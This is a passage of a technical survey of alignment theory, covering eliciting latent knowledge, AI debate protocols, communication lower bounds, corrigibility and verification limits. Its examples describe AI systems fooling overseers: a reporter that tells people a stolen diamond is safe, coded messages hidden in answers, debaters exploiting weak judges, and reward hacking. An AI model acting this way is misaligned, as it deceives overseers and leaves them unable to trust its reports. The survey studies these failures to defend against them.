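The theorem covers only methods that use behaviour alone, or behaviour and a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system also needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly infer each other's wishes and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

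The barrier no longer applies with the right assumption, but a wrong one can cause serious errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research on this problem since 2018. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that an incorrect model of how people choose almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. Another group found that, when actions can vary continuously, even tiny errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

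*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) tries to assume less by replacing a detailed model of people's mistakes with a declared limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour. The method keeps only the reward functions that fit everyone's limit. If we declare that Ann's choices fall short by at most 0.5, then −R is excluded, because under −R taking the stairs falls short by 1. But a reward of zero for everything satisfies any such limit, so the method still needs another reason to reject it. The limit also has to come from somewhere other than Ann's behaviour.

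Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a system on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The system learned to infer rewards even from very poor demonstrations, and scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark. The method requires later behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, and someone must know the true rewards in those examples. An experimenter can set the rewards for a robot task, but in the hard case people can label only the easier examples, and it is unclear how a system trained on those will treat the rest.

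### A system that reports what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this question in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to account for the theft to get the video right, but the video doesn't show it.

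The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal description of the scene into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the predicted video.

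Suppose people label 1,000 scenes correctly. Both reporters give 1,000 correct answers, so training does not favour either. On a plan that would fool the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If people get ten of the labels wrong, the human simulator still matches all 1,000, while the direct translator matches only 990.

The counterexample applies to every training method that scores a reporter only on its answers to questions people can label. It still applies if people use AI assistants to label harder questions, as long as there are facts they can't determine even with that help, because a reporter could simulate the assisted person instead.

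Armstrong and Mindermann's result about behaviour is a theorem, whereas the 2021 result is an informal counterexample that describes how training could go wrong without proving that it would.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues organize their research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that method produces a bad reporter. The builder can argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If neither argument works, the builder has to propose another method. The breaker's world can be very unlikely, but the reporter's answer must be clearly false and conflict with information the predictor is using.

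In one round, the builder has a human operator control the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred ways to hack the camera. The operator uses number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the answer wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks all hundred. It does well in training but still misses an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

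In later rounds the builder tries to favour the direct translator by penalizing some feature of the human simulator. One proposal penalizes complexity, because simulating a person requires a model of everything the person believes. The breaker replies that the predictor might be so large and unfamiliar that translating its state is even more complicated than simulating a person. Other proposals penalize computing time or inconsistent answers across scenes. Christiano and colleagues found possible counterexamples to all these proposals, but they described their argument against consistency checks as "very far from watertight".

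They focus on the worst case because they fear a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Working on paper also lets them test many ideas in the time one experiment would take.

The game resembles how complexity theorists look for a proof and an oracle against it at the same time. But each of the breaker's stories defeats only one method or a loosely defined family of methods, so even many wins would not amount to a barrier result. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at about 50%.

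### The 2022 prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to act as builders. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that could handle all the counterexamples listed so far. According to its *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. It also published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries. Most entries explored ideas the Center had already considered.

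Sam Marks won a prize for suggesting that a reporter's answers should not change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief hides the theft by raising a screen that shows a false picture of the room. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, too fast for the camera to catch. An honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor might store its description of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then change the predictor's state only slightly but greatly change the world it describes, so even an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly.

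Another popular proposal was to reward a reporter for giving answers that help a second AI with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could get the reward by hiding coded information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

### From counterexample to theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a formal version of the 2021 counterexample. They call a system honest if it gives the answer that its own model of the world makes most probable. Their theorem has three assumptions:

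- The evaluator who scores the answers makes no mistakes during training.
- The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training.

Under these conditions, training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of one that answers honestly. For example, an engineer might label ordinary code correctly but miss subtle bugs in code designed to mislead. If all the training examples are ordinary code, predicting whether the code works and predicting what the engineer would say score equally well in training. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes also occur in training and follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally in all situations will reproduce them.

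The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, since a method that favours neither of two systems may produce the wrong one. Real training methods favour some solutions over others with the same score, and the theorem doesn't establish which of the two systems they favour. It shows that a guarantee of honesty has to come from such a preference, or from something other than the system's answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world using the same variables. This leaves out the problem of translating between unfamiliar concepts, which takes up much of the 2021 report.

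### Looking inside the system

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives an example of how internal information could help. Alice has a full house in a poker game against Bob, who can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. She calls, and two different decision procedures could have led her to do so. She may want to win money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, in which case she estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls because his confidence suggests that he holds the two cards, which puts it below half.

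To use this, an observer has to know which parts of Alice's procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob. The same difficulty arises with neural networks. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work by Collin Burns and colleagues, who found, without using labels, patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether statements are true. If researchers can test such a pattern only on statements they can check, it might track what people believe rather than what is true. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not cover methods that look inside a model, but the breaker can still use the human simulator against them.

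The Alignment Research Center later made its approach depend on mathematically formalizing the practice of treating quantities as independent until there is evidence that they are connected. In a May 2025 post listed on the forum page *eliciting latent knowledge*, David Matolcsi wrote about low-probability estimation as an obstacle to the Center's agenda.

### Settling for likely cases

Developers could also accept a method that works in the cases they expect to meet. Neither result shows that dishonest generalization is likely. Christiano and colleagues note that many optimists expect systems trained on easy questions to answer hard ones honestly too, or weaker AI to help solve the problem before it becomes dangerous.

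*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a recent attempt to encourage good generalization, trains a language model under many levels of oversight quality, tells the model which level applies, and then asks for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would approve. Some contestants proposed a similar idea in 2022. The Center objected that a system might learn how each level of evaluator behaves and still respond badly to a level that never occurred in training. This objection doesn't show that the method will fail, but it is a reason to test the method on questions whose answers the evaluators in training could not have checked.

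However, an AI that searches for plans with good ratings can make rare failures much more common. If only one plan in a million would fool the camera, a search through a billion plans would find about a thousand that do. A human simulator would rate each of these as highly as a plan that protects the diamond.

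## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

If a plan could fool the people who rate it, one remedy is to train a second AI to show them its flaws. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a game and used complexity theory to argue that it could work even when the AI systems are far more capable than the judge.

### The debate game

Two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said more that was true and useful. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system, Alice, answers Alaska while the other, Bob, answers Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought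 of either point, but can understand both.

Developers would train the systems by having them debate copies of themselves, much as AlphaZero learned to play Go. Irving and colleagues hoped that telling the truth would then be the best strategy. This depends on their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where it holds.

A debate can be much shorter than the full argument for an answer because it follows only the points on which the two sides disagree. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

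1. Alice has to split her total between two ranges. She claims 4 primes below 8 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the 3.
2. Alice claims 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the 2.
3. Alice claims 1 prime in 12 and 13, and 1 in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the claim about 14 and 15.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime but 15 is. Bob disputes the claim about 15.
5. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

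The judge has done four small additions and checked one number. Alice could have split her total differently, but at least one part would still have been wrong. If she had given the correct total and split it correctly, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute. A debate about the number of primes below 2^100 would need only about 100 rounds.

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H and proved that, if both sides play optimally, debate lets H settle any problem in PSPACE. By itself, H can solve the problems in P. If an AI proposes a solution x and H checks it, they can solve the problems in NP. If a second AI may reply with an objection y, the first AI wins when there is an x such that H accepts for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many turns, the result is a quantified formula of the kind that defines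 TQBF, which is PSPACE-complete.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In their only experiment, which was small, two programs each tried to convince an image classifier which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing single pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Human judgement as an oracle

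Training one AI would be simpler than training two, but the single-prover protocol in the proof of IP = PSPACE needs a formula for the judge's decisions. The protocol uses arithmetization, which turns that formula into a polynomial, and nobody has such a formula for human judgement. Even if a person can say whether any given contract clause is misleading, the verifier would also need verdicts on clauses that can't exist, such as one whose binary code contains a 6 in place of a 0 or 1.

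In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) model human judgement as an oracle that the debaters and the judge can consult. They note that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false in that setting. The theorem about debate stays true with any oracle, because the judge can consult the oracle at any time and the debaters' turns still correspond to the quantifiers in the formula.

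A theorem about interactive proofs must therefore relativize before anyone can apply it to a human judge, even though a relativizing proof is too weak to settle P versus NP. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats relativization as a requirement for any such result to be relevant to AI safety.

Chen and colleagues also cite a barrier to using only one prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover protocol works for every computation with an oracle. Suppose a task's outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" answers to 10,000 questions is odd. Changing one answer changes the outcome, but a verifier who checks 100 answers will miss a single false one 99% of the time. If the answers are random, the verifier can do no better than to check nearly all of them.

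Chen and colleagues avoid this barrier by restricting the computation or the oracle. They call a computation robust if its outcome stays the same when a small proportion of the oracle's answers change. If that proportion is 1%, a prover defending a false outcome has to falsify more than 1% of the answers, and a random sample of 500 answers has a more than 99% chance of including a false one. The full protocol must also check that the prover asked the right questions, since later questions can depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues argue that tasks relying on human judgement ought to be robust anyway, because people make mistakes.

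Their other protocol assumes the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, much as Aaronson and Wigderson did when they defined algebrization. The verifier then needs only one query, but the guarantee covers only provers limited to polynomial time. One can extend a database to such a polynomial, but this doesn't help with a human judge, who can't answer questions at the points the extension adds.

### Doubly-efficient debate

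Under the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need exponential time, which no real system has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras required that the honest debater be able to win with polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

One example is an AI that drafts a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars and no expert has time to read every draft. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes every step of the reasoning that supports her answer. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each step is either mechanical or a single question to a person, so the protocol works for any oracle.

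For reasoning with T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computation, but the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. If T is a million, T log T is about 20 million, and the judge still checks one disputed step. *Debate is efficient with your time*, a paper from February 2026, measures the judge's effort more finely, by the number of bits of the debate that the judge has to inspect.

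People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and his coauthors also allow the oracle to give random answers. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

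This version requires that small errors in such estimates do not add up to a large error in the conclusion. A constant K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to these errors. If K = 1, shifting every probability by at most one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by no more than one point. The number of human judgements grows with K^2 and still does not depend on T, but the constant factors are large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step, so a practical version would have to use a much rougher estimate.

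A more basic limitation is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. An AI may quickly reach a conclusion by methods that would take far too many steps to write out in this form. The theorems also treat whatever people answer as correct, so a debater can win by appealing to a mistaken belief that the judges share, much as the human simulator gets good ratings by reporting what people would believe.

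### Obfuscated arguments

When an argument is too long to write out, the debaters can split it up, as Alice did with her count of primes, and expand only the disputed part. Bob then has to know which part is false. The 2018 theorem assumed he could always work this out, but a system with limited computing power may not be able to.

In 2020, after running debates between people about physics problems, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a difficulty they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false conclusion in which both sides knew that some step was wrong but neither could find it.

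Suppose Alice, who is debating Bob, claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. To dispute a claim that is false, Bob would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and there is no known efficient way to find out.

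Bob can rarely find the false claim by guessing. If each false claim splits into ten claims of which only one is false, he will guess correctly for six rounds in a row about once in a million debates. The judge cannot rely on Bob's word that the argument contains a mistake, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. Checking a step would rarely help the judge tell these cases apart, because almost every step is true even in the flawed argument.

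### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely it is that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
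4. They repeat the process with that subclaim. Alice gains if Bob's new estimates disagree with his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
5. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with human judgement.

In the example of the 600-digit number, suppose one of the ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a probability of 90%. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she splits that claim in the same way, his next estimate will be off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains little, and Bob only has to report his uncertainty honestly.

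Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit what she gains by lying without using much more computation than she does. The extra computation grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q, because it contains a factor of 2^(3q). That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice must split each claim into only a few parts. The proof builds Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would find one.

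An honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is judged wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and at every stage of the argument.

For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Defeating the claim requires overturning at least two of the eight. If two are picked at random, each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, but the claim always fails, so ρ is 4. In a proof whose 100 steps must all be right, overturning one step at random gives each step a 1/100 chance of being overturned, but the proof always fails, so ρ is 100.

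Without stability, Bob could spread a large error over many subclaims so that each estimate was only slightly wrong, and Alice would have no large error to point out. Stability also affects how many debates developers need to get a useful training signal, which is about ρ^d for debates with d rounds. If ten subclaims all support a conclusion and any six would be enough, ρ is 2. Six rounds then require about 64 debates, compared with a million when Bob has to guess where the flaw is.

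The protocol needs stability only to let true arguments win. If a true argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it by giving its subclaims low probabilities, so the protocol rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

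An earlier preprint's version of the theorem contained an error because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

The most recent large test used questions on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

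Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges took part in consultancy, in which they questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. When groups of judges cast weighted votes after a debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These results favour debate over consultancy, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than the 50% expected from chance. Developers who trained an AI on those verdicts would reward the wrong side in more than two out of five debates.

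AI judges gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues did not assign them a starting belief, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could have been due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Debate improved the human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%.

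Comparing debate with consultancy may make debate look better than it is, because the consultant in these experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies with a baseline that is harder to beat, in which people could freely question a strong model that was not assigned a side. None of the oversight methods tested did better than this overall. When the model is usually right, people do well just by asking it. The results are weaker evidence about cases where the model might deceive them.

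*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes a study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in skill between the overseer and the system, but every method did worse as the system became stronger relative to the overseer.

A few researchers have used debate to train models instead of only testing debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and coauthors found in 2026 that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and coauthors found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's ratings. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

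The debates Carro and colleagues ran were too short to test obfuscation properly. Six turns of 100 words leave little room for an argument with thousands of steps, so their results mostly show how well judges can follow short arguments.

### Whether obfuscation is a barrier to debate

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists several things debate still needs, including a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and a guarantee that the debaters explore enough strategies in training. UK AISI also lists two open problems, which are that the estimator needs more computing power than the prover and that human judges make systematic errors.

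So far, though, obfuscation is an obstacle only to particular protocols. It defeats recursive debates in which the honest side has to point to the false step. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it because Alice writes out every step and Bob has time to check them all. Prover–estimator debate avoids it when the argument is stable. The example of the 600-digit number shows only that searching for factors is a bad way to debate whether a number is prime. Bob could present the standard primality test instead, and the judge could follow a debate about that.

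The unsolved cases are conclusions that an AI can support only with a long, unstable argument. Prover–estimator debate rejects these arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a better protocol could accept them. A barrier to debate would be a theorem that every protocol with computationally limited debaters must either reject some sound arguments of this kind or accept some flawed ones. A natural counter-model would be a flawed argument that neither the debaters nor the judge had enough computing power to distinguish from a sound one. Factoring provides examples for one style of argument, so a proof of this kind would probably rest on a cryptographic assumption, as the natural proofs barrier does.

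## Guarantees over all values or all inputs

A barrier to debate would leave developers free to try another method, but several recent papers argue for limits on alignment by any method. Some argue that there are too many human values to convey to a machine, and others that nobody can check a system on every input it might receive.

### Alignment as agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a communication problem. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks, which can also stand for values such as honesty or privacy. Each task has D possible states of the world and a function that scores every state. Each agent knows something about the true state and has its own initial beliefs about the rest. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every task, any two agents' expected scores differ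 by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

Suppose the value is privacy, and the question is whether an assistant should give a caller a customer's address. A person expects a score of 0.2 and the AI expects 0.7. If ε is 0.05, they have to keep exchanging messages until their expectations are within 0.05 of each other, such as 0.30 and 0.33.

The model extends Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two rational people who start with the same beliefs must have equal estimates if their current estimates are common knowledge. In 2005 Aaronson studied how many messages people need to reach approximate agreement. Nayebi doesn't assume that the agents start with the same beliefs, but does assume that they are honest and perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. If alignment is hard even for them, Nayebi argues, it can only be harder in practice.

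### What the lower bound proves

Nayebi's main result is that, for some tasks and initial beliefs, every protocol must exchange on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. According to this formula, twice as many tasks cost twice as much, and twice as many agents cost four times as much. Precision is cheap, since making ε a thousand times smaller adds only about ten bits for each task and pair of agents. The number of states, D, does not appear.

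The proof is in the 2025 preprint of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*:

1. Give each agent a random whole number from a range of 2^n values. The score is the sum of all the numbers divided by 2^(n+1), so the uncertainty about each number can change the score by up to 1/2.
2. Take any two agents. If one sends the other only t bits about its number, their estimates agree to within ε with probability at most 2ε · 2^t. So t must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)).
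3. Multiply by the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, and by the number of tasks.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each pair needs about 5.6 bits. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, which gives about 27,600 bits per task.

The third step is wrong, because one message can inform many agents at once. Suppose each of the hundred agents announces the first six binary digits of its position in the range. Everyone then knows each contribution to within 1/128. If they all use the midpoint for the unknown part, no two estimates differ by more than 1/128, which is less than 0.01. This takes only 600 bits. If agents can send only private messages, they can send their digits to a coordinator, who returns the total to each agent. That takes fewer than 2,000 bits. So in Nayebi's own example the number of bits grows roughly in proportion to N, and the proof does not support the factor of N². The factor of M is sound,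 because the numbers for different tasks are unrelated.

Communication proportional to M becomes impractical only when M is astronomically large. One person and one AI could agree on a million unrelated values by exchanging about 5.6 million bits, or 700 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. Nayebi's example of an M that is too large is a separate value for every state of the world. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, that means 2^100 values. But no brain could store that many unrelated opinions, and if people's opinions follow from a shorter list of principles, conveying the principles would be enough.

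Nayebi describes the result as a limit on alignment itself, whatever the method. It covers every way of exchanging messages, including debate and the rating of answers, but it is a worst-case result. It shows that some conceivable sets of values are too large to convey and leaves open whether human values are among them. Shannon's counting argument similarly proves that hard functions exist without identifying one. Nayebi's result also assumes that the agents must agree about everything. An AI that asks about a value only when a decision depends on it could avoid most of the communication.

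A bound for a narrower class of protocols depends on the number of states, D. In these protocols, each bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor, and the agents must first settle on shared initial beliefs. The bound on the number of bits they exchange then includes D multiplied by the distance between their original beliefs. For agents with limited computing power that learn by random sampling, the number of samples can grow exponentially with D.

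Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Random sampling does miss rare dangerous states. If one turns up once in a billion random samples, a million samples will miss it 99.9% of the time. But the bound does not apply to testers who know where to look, and Nayebi advises concentrating on the states where mistakes would do the most harm. Nayebi still presented this conclusion and the one about values in a talk in June 2026.

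### Five ranked goals

If alignment gets harder as the number of values grows, one response is to choose only a few. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a small set meant to make a system corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. Under requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015, a corrigible system shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown, builds only successors that do the same, and otherwise pursues its task.

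Nayebi's system has five goals, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that change which other goals remain achievable.
5. Do the task well.

The system maximizes a weighted sum of its scores on these goals, and the weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the rest. Suppose the weights are 1,000, 300, 100, 50 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. Acting without approval changes the score for waiting from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 2,000 points. Improvements on the other four goals could add at most 570.

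Nayebi proves that in a one-round game where the assistant can act, wait for approval or switch itself off, the best policy is always to wait and tell the truth. This follows almost directly from the scores, since waiting earns +1 and both alternatives earn −1.

The same paper proves that no system that maximizes an ordinary single reward can be corrigible in every environment, partly because some environments include an action that rewires the reward to a higher value. But the five weighted goals also add up to a single number, and the one-round game has no rewiring action, so the guarantee doesn't show that a system with five goals would resist rewiring.

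Another theorem covers games with many rounds, in which the system has learned its goals imperfectly. It limits the probability that the system ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, but only under very restrictive conditions. Let γ be the discount factor, the value today of one point earned in the next round. The theorem requires a certain safety margin, which is never larger than the fourth goal's weight, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum value). The first three weights are all larger than the fourth, so this sum is more than four times the fourth weight. Therefore γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, and γ less than 1/9. Such a system would rather have one point now than nine points in the next round. The limit on the failure probability also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so unless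 the errors are tiny, it soon exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out.

In the hard case, corrigibility also depends on what people know when they approve a plan. Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes that they shut the system down whenever their information makes that the better choice, but a plan that would fool the vault's camera makes that information misleading. An assistant that says nothing gets the maximum score for truthfulness, so it could leave out the theft, and only the goal of avoiding irreversible changes would count against the plan. Developers would also have to train the assistant's truthfulness on questions whose answers they know, which brings back the human simulator problem.

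### Rice's theorem and neural networks

Another approach is to let developers build a system however they like and then check whether it has a desired property. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can do this for every program if the property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

The proof shows that a checker for harmful answers could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given chatbot ever gives a harmful answer. Take any program P, and build a chatbot that runs P in the background, answers harmlessly unless P halts, and then gives a harmful answer. Running the checker on this chatbot would determine whether P halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program.

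Nayebi uses this argument to show that no algorithm can decide whether a hacked agent will ever misbehave, and extends it to oversight protocols such as debate by treating the protocol as an oracle. Turing's proof relativizes, so a checker that uses an oracle still fails if the agents it examines can consult the same one. The extension doesn't cover a checker whose oracle the agents can't consult.

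A language model with a fixed context window and finite precision has only finitely many possible inputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. In principle one could test every input, but there are far too many to do so in practice. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete. Their proof uses networks with units that output max(0, x), which can imitate logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, x + y − 1) is "x and y", and 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) is "x or y". One can therefore turn a 3SAT formula into a network in which finding an input that produces a forbidden output means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

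### Sound, complete and tractable checks

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines these results into a trilemma. A check of alignment over every possible input can't have all three of these properties:

- Sound: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Complete: it certifies every aligned system.
- Tractable: its running time is polynomial in the size of the system.

If P ≠ NP, the trilemma for ordinary neural networks follows from the theorem of Katz and his colleagues. The theorem then rules out any fast procedure that gives the right answer for every network and every property of this kind.

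Agarwal also gives a separate, much weaker argument from limited evidence. In its example, a system outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than a threshold θ, and the system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell them apart. Agarwal concludes that no finite number of tests can certify behaviour on infinitely many inputs.

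But a single test at x = 0.05 separates these two systems. Agarwal avoids this in the lower bound by choosing the standard for alignment after the tester has chosen the inputs, whereas a real tester would know the standard. A checker that can read the system's parameters needs no tests, because it can compare θ with 0.05 directly. The argument therefore applies only to people who observe a system's outputs without examining how it works.

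Giving up any one of the three properties makes a check possible. Some solvers are sound and complete for small networks but may take exponential time. Others are sound and fast but sometimes return no verdict. One of these, interval bound propagation, uses interval arithmetic to bound a network's outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. Its bounds can be wider than necessary. If x lies between 0 and 1, it places x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated.

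Agarwal tried this method on a network with 32 hidden units that was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both of its inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of that region, but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Dividing a region into smaller boxes usually gives tighter bounds. This takes little computation with two inputs, but halving the range of each of 1,000 inputs would produce 2^1,000 boxes.

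Developers can also settle for statistical evidence, as they do with most current evaluations. If a system behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in a thousand trials under the same conditions.

Nayebi makes a stronger claim for a limited number of steps, that a randomized polynomial-time test can decide whether an agent's chance of misbehaving is exactly zero. That can't be right unless satisfiability is easy to decide. An agent could pick a random assignment for a 3SAT formula and misbehave only if the assignment satisfies it. Its chance of misbehaving would then be zero exactly when the formula has no solution. With 50 variables and one solution, the chance is about one in 10^15 per run, so a million runs without misbehavior would give almost no evidence about whether a solution exists.

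### Why people can still verify software

Aaronson's test for a proposed proof, asking what else it would prove, also works well on these theorems. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out ever knowing that an AI system is aligned. If it did, it would also rule out knowing that a sorting program is correct, because it applies to every kind of software. But people have proved sorting programs correct for all lists. The seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, both far more complicated, have machine-checked proofs of correctness.

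These proofs are possible because each one concerns a particular program, while Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. Engineers also design the program so that they can prove things about it. The argument from limited evidence fails the same test, because a program that returns x² + 1 gives a positive answer for every whole number x, and one line of algebra proves this without testing any inputs.

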